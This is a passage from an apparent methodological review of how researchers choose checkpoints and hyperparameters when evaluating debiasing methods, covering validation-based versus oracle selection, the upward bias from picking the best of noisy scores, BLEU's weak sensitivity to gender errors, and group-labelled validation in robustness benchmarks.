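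| Stress test: numbers | 41.1 | 48.2 |
| Stress test: word overlap | 59.9 | 66.0 |
| SNLI-hard | 80.9 | 81.0 |

The right-hand column comes from oracle selection and is useful here only for comparison. It is probably optimistic for HANS, where the two parts of the split can contain sentences from the same templates. Compared with oracle selection, choosing the checkpoint on MNLI gave scores 2.7 points lower on HANS and 7.1 points lower on the number test. The difference was almost zero on SNLI-hard, a set of difficult SNLI examples that resemble the validation data much more closely.

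Choosing checkpoints on HANS instead of MNLI barely reduced the run-to-run standard deviation on HANS, from 1.57 points to 1.51. Both figures are below the 2.1 to 3 points estimated earlier from the hundred runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen. Choosing among the checkpoints of one run does not remove the differences between models trained with different seeds.

### How the rule can reverse a ranking

Choosing the checkpoint on validation data can lower the challenge-set score more for one method than for another, which matters most when comparing them. If every checkpoint of the undebiased baseline relies on the shortcut, its challenge-set score is low whichever one researchers keep. A debiasing method may have some checkpoints that use the shortcut heavily and others that use it little, so its score depends much more on the choice.

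Selection by validation accuracy may favor late or early checkpoints, depending on the training schedule. The schedule of Utama and colleagues gradually restores some weight to down-weighted examples, so its later checkpoints have trained on something closer to ordinary data, and selection would tend to keep a late one. An adversarial method's debiasing may instead grow stronger during training if its discriminator needs time to become effective, and selection would then tend to keep an early checkpoint.

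The following example is invented. Two debiasing methods each have one run with three checkpoints, and all scores are percentages.

| Checkpoint | Validation accuracy | Challenge-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, first | 84.5 | 62.0 |
| Method A, second | 84.2 | 66.0 |
| Method A, last | 83.9 | 70.0 |
| Method B, first | 83.6 | 63.0 |
| Method B, second | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| Method B, last | 84.3 | 67.0 |

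If the authors keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, they test the first checkpoint of A and the last of B, and B wins by 67.0 to 62.0. If they keep the last checkpoint of each run, A wins by 70.0 to 67.0. B's score is the same both times, so the reversal comes entirely from which checkpoint of A they test. A's first and last checkpoints differ by only 0.6 points in validation accuracy, which is 12 answers in a validation set of 2,000.

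Each ranking is correct under its own rule for choosing the checkpoint, but authors who choose the rule after seeing the last column could make either method rank first.

### The highest of several noisy scores

The second fault would remain even if the validation data had no bias. Suppose m checkpoints have the same true accuracy μ, and each validation score is μ plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Here σ is the sampling error of a validation score, not the run-to-run spread.

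With two checkpoints that score a and b, the higher score is

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first part averages μ. The difference a − b has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages 0.80 times its standard deviation, so |a − b| averages 1.13σ. Half of that is 0.56σ, so the higher score of two equally good checkpoints is 0.56σ too high on average.

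For any number of checkpoints, the highest score is below μ + σz only if all m scores are. The probability of this is Φ(z)^m, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging over it gives

E[max] = μ + σ ∫ z · m φ(z) Φ(z)^(m−1) dz

where φ is the normal density. The integral is 1.03 for four checkpoints and 1.54 for ten.

For a model with a true accuracy of 84 percent, the accuracy measured on a validation set of 2,000 items has a sampling error of √(0.84 × 0.16/2000), or 0.82 points. The best of four such checkpoints would have a measured accuracy of 84.8 percent on average, and the best of ten 85.3 percent.

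This overstates the problem, because all checkpoints are scored on the same items and agree on most of them. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the noise splits into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a part specific to each checkpoint with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part averages zero and moves all scores together, so it doesn't affect which is highest. Only the specific part inflates the maximum, so the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

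The correlation follows from how often the models disagree. Let d be the share of items that exactly one of two equally accurate models gets right. The variance of the difference between their scores is d/n for n items, and it also equals 2σ²(1 − ρ). Since σ² = p(1 − p)/n for accuracy p,

1 − ρ = d / (2p(1 − p))

In the hundred BERT runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen, two models gave different labels to 6.9 percent of the MNLI validation examples on average. Using this figure for d gives ρ = 0.74, though the figure is slightly too high because two different labels can both be wrong. The table shows the expected excess in points for 2,000 items.

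| Checkpoints | Excess in units of σ | Independent scores | Scores with correlation 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.26 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.67 | 0.85 |

Neighbouring checkpoints of one run probably agree more than separate runs do, so the true excess may be smaller still. But even half a point can be larger than the real differences between late checkpoints.

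The excess affects the reported score only if that score comes from the same items used to choose the checkpoint. Testing on separate items gives a score that the selection doesn't inflate, but the chosen checkpoint may still be no better than one picked at random. The excess also grows with the number of saved checkpoints, so comparing best validation scores favours the method with more checkpoints.

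### How much of the variation is real

Selecting by validation score can find better checkpoints if the real differences between them are large compared with the noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested this for whole runs instead of checkpoints. He fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. For BERT-base, the seeds in the top 15 percent on validation scored only 0.09 points above the average seed on the test set, so keeping the seed with the best validation score would have gained almost nothing.

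Jordan also estimates how much models would differ on an unlimited supply of test items. If the answers to different items varied independently from run to run, a test score would still vary, by an amount that depends on how often each item comes out right. Subtracting this amount from the observed variance leaves the part due to real differences between models:

real variance = n/(n − 1) × [Var(score) − (1/n²) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)]

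where qᵢ is the share of runs that get item i right. For BERT-base on MRPC, the observed standard deviation was 0.80 points and the real one 0.21, so real differences made up about 7 percent of the variance. For BERT-large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, or about 86 percent.

Zhou and colleagues split the variance of BERT's scores into the same two parts, so their results can answer the same question for natural language inference. On MNLI, the total standard deviation was 0.24 points, and it would have been 0.18 if items had varied independently. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of 0.16 points for real differences. On HANS, the total was 1.51 points and the independent part only 0.10, so nearly all the variation was real, at least for sentences like those in HANS. Many of these sentences share a template, and a model's answers to them tend to change together.

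Real differences between runs are thus about nine times as large on HANS as on MNLI. The validation score is a noisy measure of the small differences on MNLI, and it barely tracks the large ones on the challenge set. Jordan found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the real standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet test data but 0.26 on a set of sketches. He considers the reason unknown.

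### A 2026 study of fine-tuned language models

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested checkpoint selection on newer language models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They did 75 fine-tuning runs with 24 configurations. The tasks were mathematics and commonsense questions, and none of the runs used a debiasing method. Each run saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, and the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points of test accuracy.

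They compared three selection rules with simply keeping the last checkpoint. The first keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model. The second generates answers to the validation questions with each checkpoint and keeps the checkpoint with the most correct answers. The third needs no reference answers. It finds the most common answer to each question among all checkpoints of the run and keeps the checkpoint whose answers match these most often.

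Choosing the checkpoint by validation loss gave test accuracy 0.76 points lower than using the last checkpoint (95 percent interval, 0.22 to 1.32 points lower). Choosing it by generated accuracy made no clear difference. In an overlapping set of 81 runs, test accuracy was 0.01 points lower than with the last checkpoint (interval for the difference, −0.27 to +0.24).

The table covers three further analyses: 60 of the mathematics runs, 12 new commonsense runs with a protocol fixed before training, and 12 runs on grade-school mathematics with a larger validation set. Each entry is the gain in points over the last checkpoint, with its 95 percent interval.

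| Selection rule | Mathematics, 305–313 validation examples | Commonsense, 1,024 questions | Grade-school mathematics, 1,024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | −0.10 (−0.97 to 1.36) |
| Highest generated accuracy | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) | 0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |
| Most agreement among checkpoints | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) | 0.03 (−0.28 to 0.39) |

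Chang and colleagues treat an interval that includes zero as inconclusive. That is right for the last column, but the intervals in the other two are narrow enough to rule out a gain of even half a point from either generation-based rule. A paper that reported only the advantage over selection by loss (0.71 points for generated accuracy in the 60 mathematics runs) would make the rule look useful when it was merely better than a poor alternative.

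Selecting checkpoints by generated accuracy worked better with more validation data. Going from 32 examples to the full set raised the result by 0.32 points in mathematics, and going from 32 to 1,024 raised it by 0.87 points in commonsense. In mathematics, though, the gain only brought the selected checkpoint from 0.31 points below the last checkpoint to about level with it.

In the same study, Chang and colleagues directly measured how much choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint inflates its score. They split the test items in half 200 times, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

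These results about noise in the scores show that a spread of several points within a run is no reason to expect that a validation set of a few hundred items can find a better checkpoint. The study did not measure how far each checkpoint relied on a shortcut, so the results provide little evidence about shortcuts and do not show that the last checkpoint is the least biased.

### Why BLEU barely registers a wrong gender

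If a system writes "el doctor" where the reference has "la doctora", it loses BLEU credit for those two words and for the longer sequences that contain them. It would lose about as much for a harmless synonym. Since BLEU pools matches over the whole test set, a few gender errors have little effect on the score.

In *Gender in Danger?*, Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) measured how little gender errors affect BLEU. Their test set, MuST-SHE, contains sentences from English talks with Italian and French translations. Every sentence has at least one word that must take a masculine or feminine form in the translation, but these words make up only about 2,000 of 30,000. They wrote a second version of each reference with the gender of all these words reversed, then scored three speech translation systems against both versions.

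Reversing every gender form lowered BLEU by only 1.8 to 3.6 points, but it lowered the share of gender-marked words that the systems matched by 23.6 to 45.9 percentage points. Each point of lost accuracy therefore corresponded to less than 0.08 points of BLEU. The effect on BLEU would be even smaller on ordinary validation text, which has fewer gender-marked words.

Two of their systems differed only in whether a tag marked the speaker's gender. For French, both scored 32.2 BLEU, but accuracy on feminine words rose from 39.6 to 53.8 percent with the tag. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) found a similar but larger effect. Models specialised by speaker gender were 30 points more accurate on gender than the base models, and the paper concludes that overall translation performance does not indicate how well a system handles gender.

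Debiasing experiments show the same separation. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, fine-tuned one translation model with four methods. Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, compared two ways of determining a sentence's gender for a discriminator, one using a "gender direction" in the model's representations and the other using the pronouns in the sentence. Gender accuracy in the table is the percentage correct on WinoMT.

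| Source and languages | Method | BLEU | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, English–German | No debiasing | 36.0 | 57.4 |
| | Balanced data | 35.4 | 72.9 |
| | Filtered synthetic data | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| | Small handcrafted dataset | 35.8 | 78.0 |
| | Contrastive learning | 36.0 | 84.7 |
| Fleisig and Fellbaum, English–French | Gender direction | 29.2 | 64.9 |
| | Pronouns | 33.0 | 62.9 |
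| Fleisig and Fellbaum, English–German | Gender direction | 31.5 | 72.7 |
| | Pronouns | 29.9 | 78.9 |

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, varies by 0.6 points while gender accuracy varies by 27.3 points. The undebiased model ties for the best spBLEU score with the debiased model that has the highest gender accuracy. Of Fleisig and Fellbaum's two methods, the one with higher BLEU has lower gender accuracy in both languages, so choosing by BLEU would have meant choosing the worse method for gender.

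BLEU can still be a guide to gender accuracy across different models. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between translation quality and gender accuracy across seven models of different sizes and designs, probably because better models are better at working out whom a pronoun refers to. But checkpoint selection compares versions of one model with nearly the same general ability, so the correlation is little help there.

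Replacing BLEU with a newer quality measure doesn't guarantee a better signal. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, used COMET, which scores translations with a trained neural network. Debiasing the OPUS-MT models changed COMET by at most 0.04 points in four languages, but this is weak evidence because gender accuracy also changed by less than a point. Their comparison of different models is more informative. For Spanish, M2M100 scored 12.9 COMET points below OPUS-MT but was 2.8 points more accurate on gender.

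### Gender accuracy late in training

BLEU is a poor guide to when training should stop because it levels off before accuracy on feminine forms does. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Gender Learning in Speech Translation*, trained systems from English into Spanish, French and Italian and tested a checkpoint after every pass over the data. BLEU rose quickly and began to level off around the 20th pass. The systems had mostly learned masculine forms after 15 percent of the training. Accuracy on feminine forms rose later, fluctuated from pass to pass, and had not levelled off when training ended.

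Stopping when BLEU levels off would thus keep a checkpoint that has learned masculine forms but is still learning feminine ones. Choosing among later checkpoints by BLEU would mean using small differences in score to pick between models with quite different accuracy on feminine forms. Systems can also rank differently on BLEU and gender accuracy. The Italian system that outputs single characters had a lower BLEU score at its best checkpoint than the one that outputs word pieces (19.1 against 20.4), but higher gender accuracy (71.2 percent against 65.6).

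### The rules that translation papers state

Papers on gender in translation differ widely in how they choose a model. An early one, *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic* (2018), compared two schedules for fine-tuning on sentences with gender labels. Two passes at the original learning rate gained two BLEU points on gender-sensitive sentences but lost 0.38 overall. Ten passes at a tenth of that rate did better on both BLEU scores and on training loss, so the researchers used it for their main results.

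| Source | What the researchers chose | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic* | One of two fine-tuning schedules | Training loss, overall BLEU, and BLEU on gender-sensitive sentences |
| Savoldi and colleagues | When to stop, and the best checkpoint | Loss on validation talks balanced between male and female speakers, stopping after five passes without improvement |
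| Fleisig and Fellbaum | One to five passes over the data | Manual tuning on a development set, with its BLEU scores listed |
| Lee and colleagues | When to stop, with a test every 100 steps | Gender accuracy on the development part of a gender benchmark, MT-GenEval |
| *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* | No checkpoint | The method edits a finished model |

None of the five papers reports simply keeping the checkpoint with the highest BLEU. Fleisig and Fellbaum may have come closest, since BLEU is the only development score they list. Their tuning also gave the methods different amounts of training. In French, the gender-direction model trained for one pass and the pronoun model for two, so the difference between their results reflects both the method and the extra pass.

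Because papers choose checkpoints by different rules, it is risky to copy scores from one paper into another's table. For English to German, the best WinoMT accuracy is 78.9 percent in Fleisig and Fellbaum and 84.7 percent in Lee and colleagues. The underlying models differ, and Lee and colleagues also used gender accuracy to choose when to stop training, which requires group-labelled data and is discussed in the next section. Anyone comparing the two numbers in one table would attribute the effects of all these differences to the debiasing method. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem for three earlier methods by fine-tuning their own model with each one.

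### What validation scores are good for

Validation selection remains common for good reasons. Scoring a checkpoint on a few thousand items takes far less computing than training another run. The method needs no labels for gender or for the shortcut, so researchers can use it when they do not know which bias to look for, or when nobody has built a challenge set for their language. It also means they do not use the challenge set to choose the checkpoint.

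Validation scores are most useful for catching failed runs. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, test accuracy varied by more than 15 points between seeds. Most of this variation reflected real differences between the models, and seeds that did badly on validation also tended to do badly on the test. The shallow model that Utama and colleagues advise discarding is an equally clear example of a failed run, since it never did better than guessing.

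BLEU can likewise catch damage to a translation system that gender accuracy alone would miss. In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, removing gender information from every token in the vocabulary produced garbled translations, for which a gender score is meaningless. When the researchers edited only the words for professions, INLP still lowered BLEU noticeably as gender accuracy rose, while two other methods hardly changed BLEU.

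A minimum validation score is enough to catch failed checkpoints, and it is much less sensitive to both faults than choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint. If healthy checkpoints score around 84 percent on MNLI and failed ones near 33, a minimum of 75 separates them despite half a point of luck in each score. It also keeps a debiased checkpoint that loses a point or two of validation accuracy because it no longer uses the shortcut. Researchers still need a rule for choosing among the checkpoints that pass. Keeping the last one is simple, but the result depends on the length of training, which they must also fix before they see the challenge-set scores.

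## Choosing models with data that resemble the test set

In-distribution validation data barely show whether a model relies on a shortcut, so many researchers choose their models with data that do. Some score every checkpoint and setting on the challenge set itself and report the best result, which is called oracle selection. Others use separate validation data with group labels, which record each example's class and the attribute that forms the shortcut, such as a mention of religion in a comment. This avoids reusing the test examples, but the labels still reveal which shortcut the test will penalise.

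Either practice can lead to less biased models than choosing by validation accuracy. But the result then depends on information about the test set as well as on the debiasing method, and some methods can use more of that information than others.

### How the test set leaks into the result

Suppose a debiasing method has 20 equally good settings, and researchers train one run with each and report the best HANS score. If the standard deviation across runs is 2.6 points, the formula for the highest of several scores puts the best run 1.87 standard deviations, or 4.9 points, above the average. A baseline trained once gets no such advantage. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds would show that this advantage was luck, but testing the original run on new HANS sentences would not, because runs really do differ on HANS.

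Tuning the strength of debiasing on data that resemble the test set can fit a method to the test set's mix of labels. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports that BERT recognised 96.9 percent of the duplicate questions in PAWS but only 9.8 percent of the non-duplicates. Debiasing with product of experts changed these figures to 71.0 and 49.9 percent. If 31.3 percent of the pairs are duplicates, as in the Quora part of PAWS as a whole, overall accuracy rises from about 37 to 57 percent. A program that always answers "different" would score 68.7 percent. Choosing the strength by overall PAWS accuracy therefore rewards a method for answering "different" more often, whether or not it handles word order any better, and the undebiased baseline has no such setting to adjust.

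### VQA-CP, a benchmark without a validation set

The clearest case of this problem is in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. The VQA-CP benchmark tests whether models look at the image or guess from the wording of the question. Its designers grouped the examples in an existing dataset, VQA v2, by the question's opening words and its answer, then randomly assigned each group to training or test. An answer that is common for a type of question in training is therefore often rare in the test set. The benchmark has no official validation set, and in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found that almost all methods used the test set to choose models.

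They built some deliberately useless methods to show how little a high score might mean. One ignores the image and counts how often each answer follows the question's opening words in training. It then guesses at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to those counts. If the training answers are 90 percent "yes" and 10 percent "no", it says "no" 90 percent of the time. On a test set with the opposite proportions, it would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. Another takes an ordinary trained model and rules out its highest-scoring answer.

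They also tried a more conventional debiasing method, which pairs questions with random images during training and penalises the model if it still answers correctly. A weight λ sets its strength. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is for 8,000 examples held out from the training data. The learned mixin variant in the last row has the best overall test score among the earlier methods they list.

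| Method | Test, yes/no questions | Test, number questions | Test, other questions | Test, all | Held-out training data, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| Favourite answer forbidden | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 51.15 | 59.28 |
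| Random images, λ = 12 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |
| Learned mixin | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 52.01 | – |

Random guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. The random-image method's results depend on how λ is chosen on the test set. Choosing it by overall accuracy gives λ = 12 and a gain of 16.6 points over ordinary training, which would have been a record. But accuracy on the "other" questions, which are hard to guess, rose by only 0.25 points, and accuracy on the held-out training data fell by 10.5 points. Choosing λ by accuracy on the "other" questions gives λ = 5 and a gain of 2.0 points on them. That gain is more likely to be a real improvement, though this choice also used the test set.

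Checkpoint selection has the same problem. Random guesses can beat a trained model on some questions, so a model may score best early in training or even before training starts, as Teney and colleagues point out. Stopping at the best test score would then keep a model that has learned very little.

Researchers usually missed the drop in accuracy on ordinary data because they measured it after retraining the model on VQA v2. Answers in VQA v2 are more evenly distributed, so a method that reverses the usual answers does little harm there. With λ = 12, accuracy after retraining fell by only 2.7 points.

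Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, with 8,000 training examples held out for the ordinary test. They also recommend analysing only the "other" questions, tuning baselines as carefully as new methods, averaging small gains over several seeds, and showing that a method's effect grows with its strength setting. For future benchmarks, they suggest several train-test splits with different kinds and degrees of shift, so that a method cannot succeed by exploiting one known reversal.

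### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the selection rule matters with all else equal. Domain generalisation means training on several collections of data, such as photographs and paintings, and testing on a collection left out of training, such as cartoons. Using their testbed, DomainBed, they compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test collection, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

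They applied three selection rules. Training-domain validation pools held-out examples from the training collections and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. Leave-one-domain-out trains with each training collection left out in turn, scores each model on the missing collection, and uses the setting with the best average score to retrain on all the training collections. The oracle rule selects models using held-out examples from the test collection. To limit this leak, they evaluated only the final checkpoint of each run, once per setting, and did not allow early stopping.

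The table gives average test accuracy in percent. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), one of the specialised methods, looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training collection. The last two columns are for Colored MNIST, where a model that relies on colour scores poorly on the test set.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM | Best specialised method | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
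|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Changing the rule for choosing models moved the average for ordinary training by up to 5.1 points, while no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than 0.9 points under any one rule. With training-domain validation, ordinary training beat the best earlier published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning explain this, and note that some rival methods might improve with the same changes. These results cover methods and image models from 2020, but they show how a weak baseline can make a specialised method look necessary.

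The ranking also changes with the selection rule, as IRM is a point behind ordinary training under training-domain validation but slightly ahead under the oracle. Switching to the oracle raises IRM's score on Colored MNIST by 18.4 points and ordinary training's by 6.5. Without that dataset, IRM would be about 1.8 points behind under the oracle too. Some settings make IRM ignore colour, but finding them requires data in which colour is misleading. If a table compared IRM under the oracle with a baseline chosen on training-domain data, IRM's reported gain would come partly from the selection rule.

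Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and that its designers are responsible for supplying one. They accept oracle results as an intermediate step for unfinished methods if researchers label the results as such and limit access to the test data. They point out that without a limit, researchers could train on the test data.

### Challenge sets with no development split

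Authors who test on HANS and similar sets face the same problem, because challenge sets often lack a development split for tuning. Clark and colleagues tuned on the test set, while Utama and colleagues, in *Mind the Trade-off*, left the learned mixin's penalty weight at its default value because they had no suitable data for tuning it.

Keeping a default setting avoids leaking more test information but can put a rival method at a disadvantage. Over five runs, the learned mixin averaged 64.9 percent on HANS, against 69.2 for product of experts and 69.1 for Utama and colleagues' own method, confidence regularisation. Some of that gap could come from an unsuitable weight. The default may also contain test information, since it probably comes from Clark and colleagues' tuning. Later authors can therefore inherit a leak without tuning on HANS themselves.

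Utama and colleagues say an advantage of confidence regularisation is that it has no hyperparameter for debiasing strength. The method trains a model on another model's predictions, after making those predictions less confident on examples where a bias-only model gives the correct answer a high probability. That probability sets the size of the reduction for each example, so there is no overall strength to tune on HANS. This removes one way for test data to influence the model, though researchers can still change a method's design after seeing its challenge-set scores.

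Many papers don't state their model selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found this in domain generalisation and warn that their authors may have used the test data. A reader can't tell whether a method was left untuned, which biases the comparison against it, or tuned on the test set, which biases the comparison in its favour.

### A tuning rule for biased validation data

*Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined four earlier debiasing methods. The papers for three of them did not specify how hyperparameters and checkpoints were chosen. The fourth used a validation set with equal numbers of bias-aligned examples, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and bias-conflicting examples, where it doesn't. Building such a set takes scarce bias-conflicting examples away from training, and finding them requires labels for the training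 data.

Their alternative keeps a randomly drawn validation set and changes the score. If a is the accuracy on aligned examples and c the accuracy on conflicting ones, the Align-Conflict score is the harmonic mean:

AC = 2ac / (a + c)

One model might have 99 percent accuracy on examples that align with the shortcut and 20 percent on examples that conflict with it, while another has 80 and 60 percent. If only 0.5 percent of the validation data conflict with the shortcut, average accuracy is 98.6 percent for the first model and 79.9 percent for the second. Their Align-Conflict scores are 33.3 and 68.6, so selecting by that score instead of average accuracy changes the choice from the first model to the second.

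They trained nine methods, including ordinary training, and chose hyperparameters and checkpoints under each rule. The table gives test accuracy on bias-conflicting images, averaged over the nine methods. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the land or water behind a bird. In BFFHQ, a set of face images, the task is to recognise age and the shortcut is gender.

| Dataset | Conflicting examples in training and validation | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by Align-Conflict score |
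|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 33.31 | 52.13 |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 65.13 | 69.93 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 24.31 | 35.17 |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 90.40 | 90.46 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 51.12 | 51.30 |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 76.16 | 79.09 |

On Waterbirds with the strongest bias, the selection rule alone adds 18.8 points, more than many debiasing papers report for a method. On BFFHQ with the same share of conflicting examples, 0.5 percent, it makes almost no difference. One reason may be that the validation set contains very few conflicting images. A set of 2,000 would have only ten, so each one would change the accuracy on conflicting examples by ten points.

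These averages show that two papers with different rules can report very different scores for the same method, but they don't show whether the rule would change the order of the nine methods. The new score still needs bias labels on the validation data, a limitation Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

### Label-free methods chosen with group labels

Papers from 2025 and 2026 usually report worst-group accuracy, and many of the methods they compare need no group labels for training. Just Train Twice (JTT), a common baseline, trains a model briefly, then trains again with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, observes that researchers usually use group-labelled validation data to choose when to end the first stage, which brings back the supervision the method was meant to avoid.

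In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose hyperparameters and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy. They write that all methods in their comparison rely on group information for the final choice, even those that don't use it in training. The comparison includes two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI (the same data as MNLI, with negation words as the shortcut). After choosing the hyperparameters, they trained three runs with different seeds, which removes most of the advantage of having picked a lucky run during the search.

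In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) mark in their tables whether each method uses group labels in training, validation or neither. They list JTT and several others as using them only in validation. For comparisons without group labels, they choose models by worst-class accuracy (the accuracy on the class where the model does worst), which needs only the ordinary task labels.

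*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses worst-group validation accuracy to choose each method's strength, but mean validation loss to choose the checkpoint. *Rank2Replace* (2026), an image study, chooses settings without group labels. For every method, it adds two validation scores that give each class equal weight, then averages the sum over several seeds to choose a setting. It never uses test performance.

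The labels seem to matter more for some methods than for others. Ye and colleagues report results with and without validation group labels for BAM, which retrains with extra weight on the mistakes of a deliberately biased model. Its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 71.2 percent with the labels and 70.8 percent without them, a difference well within the spread over runs. On CivilComments it was 79.3 percent in both cases, with the same average accuracy and spreads, so selection with and without labels may have picked the same models.

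*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) found a much larger effect. When a coefficient of its method was chosen without group labels, average accuracy over five seeds was 2.1 points higher than with matched continued training, but worst-group accuracy was 12.6 points lower (95 percent interval, 3.7 to 21.6 points lower). Choosing the coefficient by lowest validation loss gave the same result in every seed. Results from models chosen with group labels therefore cannot show how well a method would work for someone who has no such labels.

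### Is a small labelled validation set a fair compromise?

Defenders of this practice make two main arguments. Lee and colleagues argue that a developer who worries about a known bias can usually afford to label a few hundred validation examples, even if labelling the whole training set would cost too much. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also remark that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would most easily start by collecting a small labelled set of them. Park and colleagues argue that if every method gets the same labels and the same selection rule, none has an unfair advantage.

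The argument from cost is reasonable, but a small validation set gives a noisy worst-group score. For a group with a true accuracy of 70 percent, 100 validation examples give a standard error of 4.6 points. Reducing this to one point takes 2,100 examples, or 33,600 for 16 equally large groups. Existing benchmarks also fall short. The smallest CivilComments group in Park and colleagues' data has 1,003 of the 148,304 training comments. If the 24,278 validation comments have the same proportions, about 164 belong to that group, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points at the same accuracy. This error matters somewhat less when two settings make many of the same mistakes, but it is still too large to separate settings that differ by a point.

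*ShakyPrepend* (2026) tuned several methods either for the loss on the worst group or for the total loss. Tuning for the worst group improved the worst-group result with 26,000 training examples, but it was unreliable with 260, and for one method it gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss did. Choosing models by their worst-group score can also be unreliable when there are many groups. In one of the more diverse settings of *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), an image benchmark, choosing by plain accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than choosing by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by the average accuracy of the three worst groups worked better, probably because that score depends less on chance in any one group.

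A developer who has group labels can also train on them. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains a model's last layer on part of the validation set, balanced by group. In Ye and colleagues' table, it reaches a worst-group accuracy of 81.8 percent on CivilComments, compared with 69.3 for JTT, which uses the labels only for selection. On MultiNLI, JTT is slightly ahead, by 72.6 to 70.8. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) adjusts training continuously to reduce the worst-group validation loss, so selection becomes part of training. When validation labels are assumed to be available, the baselines should include a method that trains on them.

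The argument from equal treatment holds only if all scores come from the same selection rule. Park and colleagues copied some rival scores from earlier papers, so their rule does not cover those runs. Even when one rule covers every method, some methods may benefit more from the labels than others, as IRM's gain on Colored MNIST shows. A shared rule supports only the claim that one method beats another when group labels are available for selection. Testing whether that advantage remains without labels requires a second set of results selected without them, which Ye and colleagues' table provides for BAM but not for JTT.

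## Setting the strength of debiasing and the amount of tuning

Most debiasing methods have a trade-off hyperparameter that can produce a range of models. At the weakest setting, the model is almost the same as the undebiased baseline. At the strongest, it may treat groups equally but get most answers wrong. Researchers choose one model from this range to report, and how they choose it can determine which method ranks best. The number of settings they try can also affect the ranking, because more tries give a method more chances of a good score.

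### From a curve to a single point

Researchers can trace a method's trade-off curve by plotting accuracy against fairness at each strength setting (for INLP, each number of projections). They can ignore any setting that another setting beats on both scores. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, which shows the highest accuracy the method reaches at each level of fairness.

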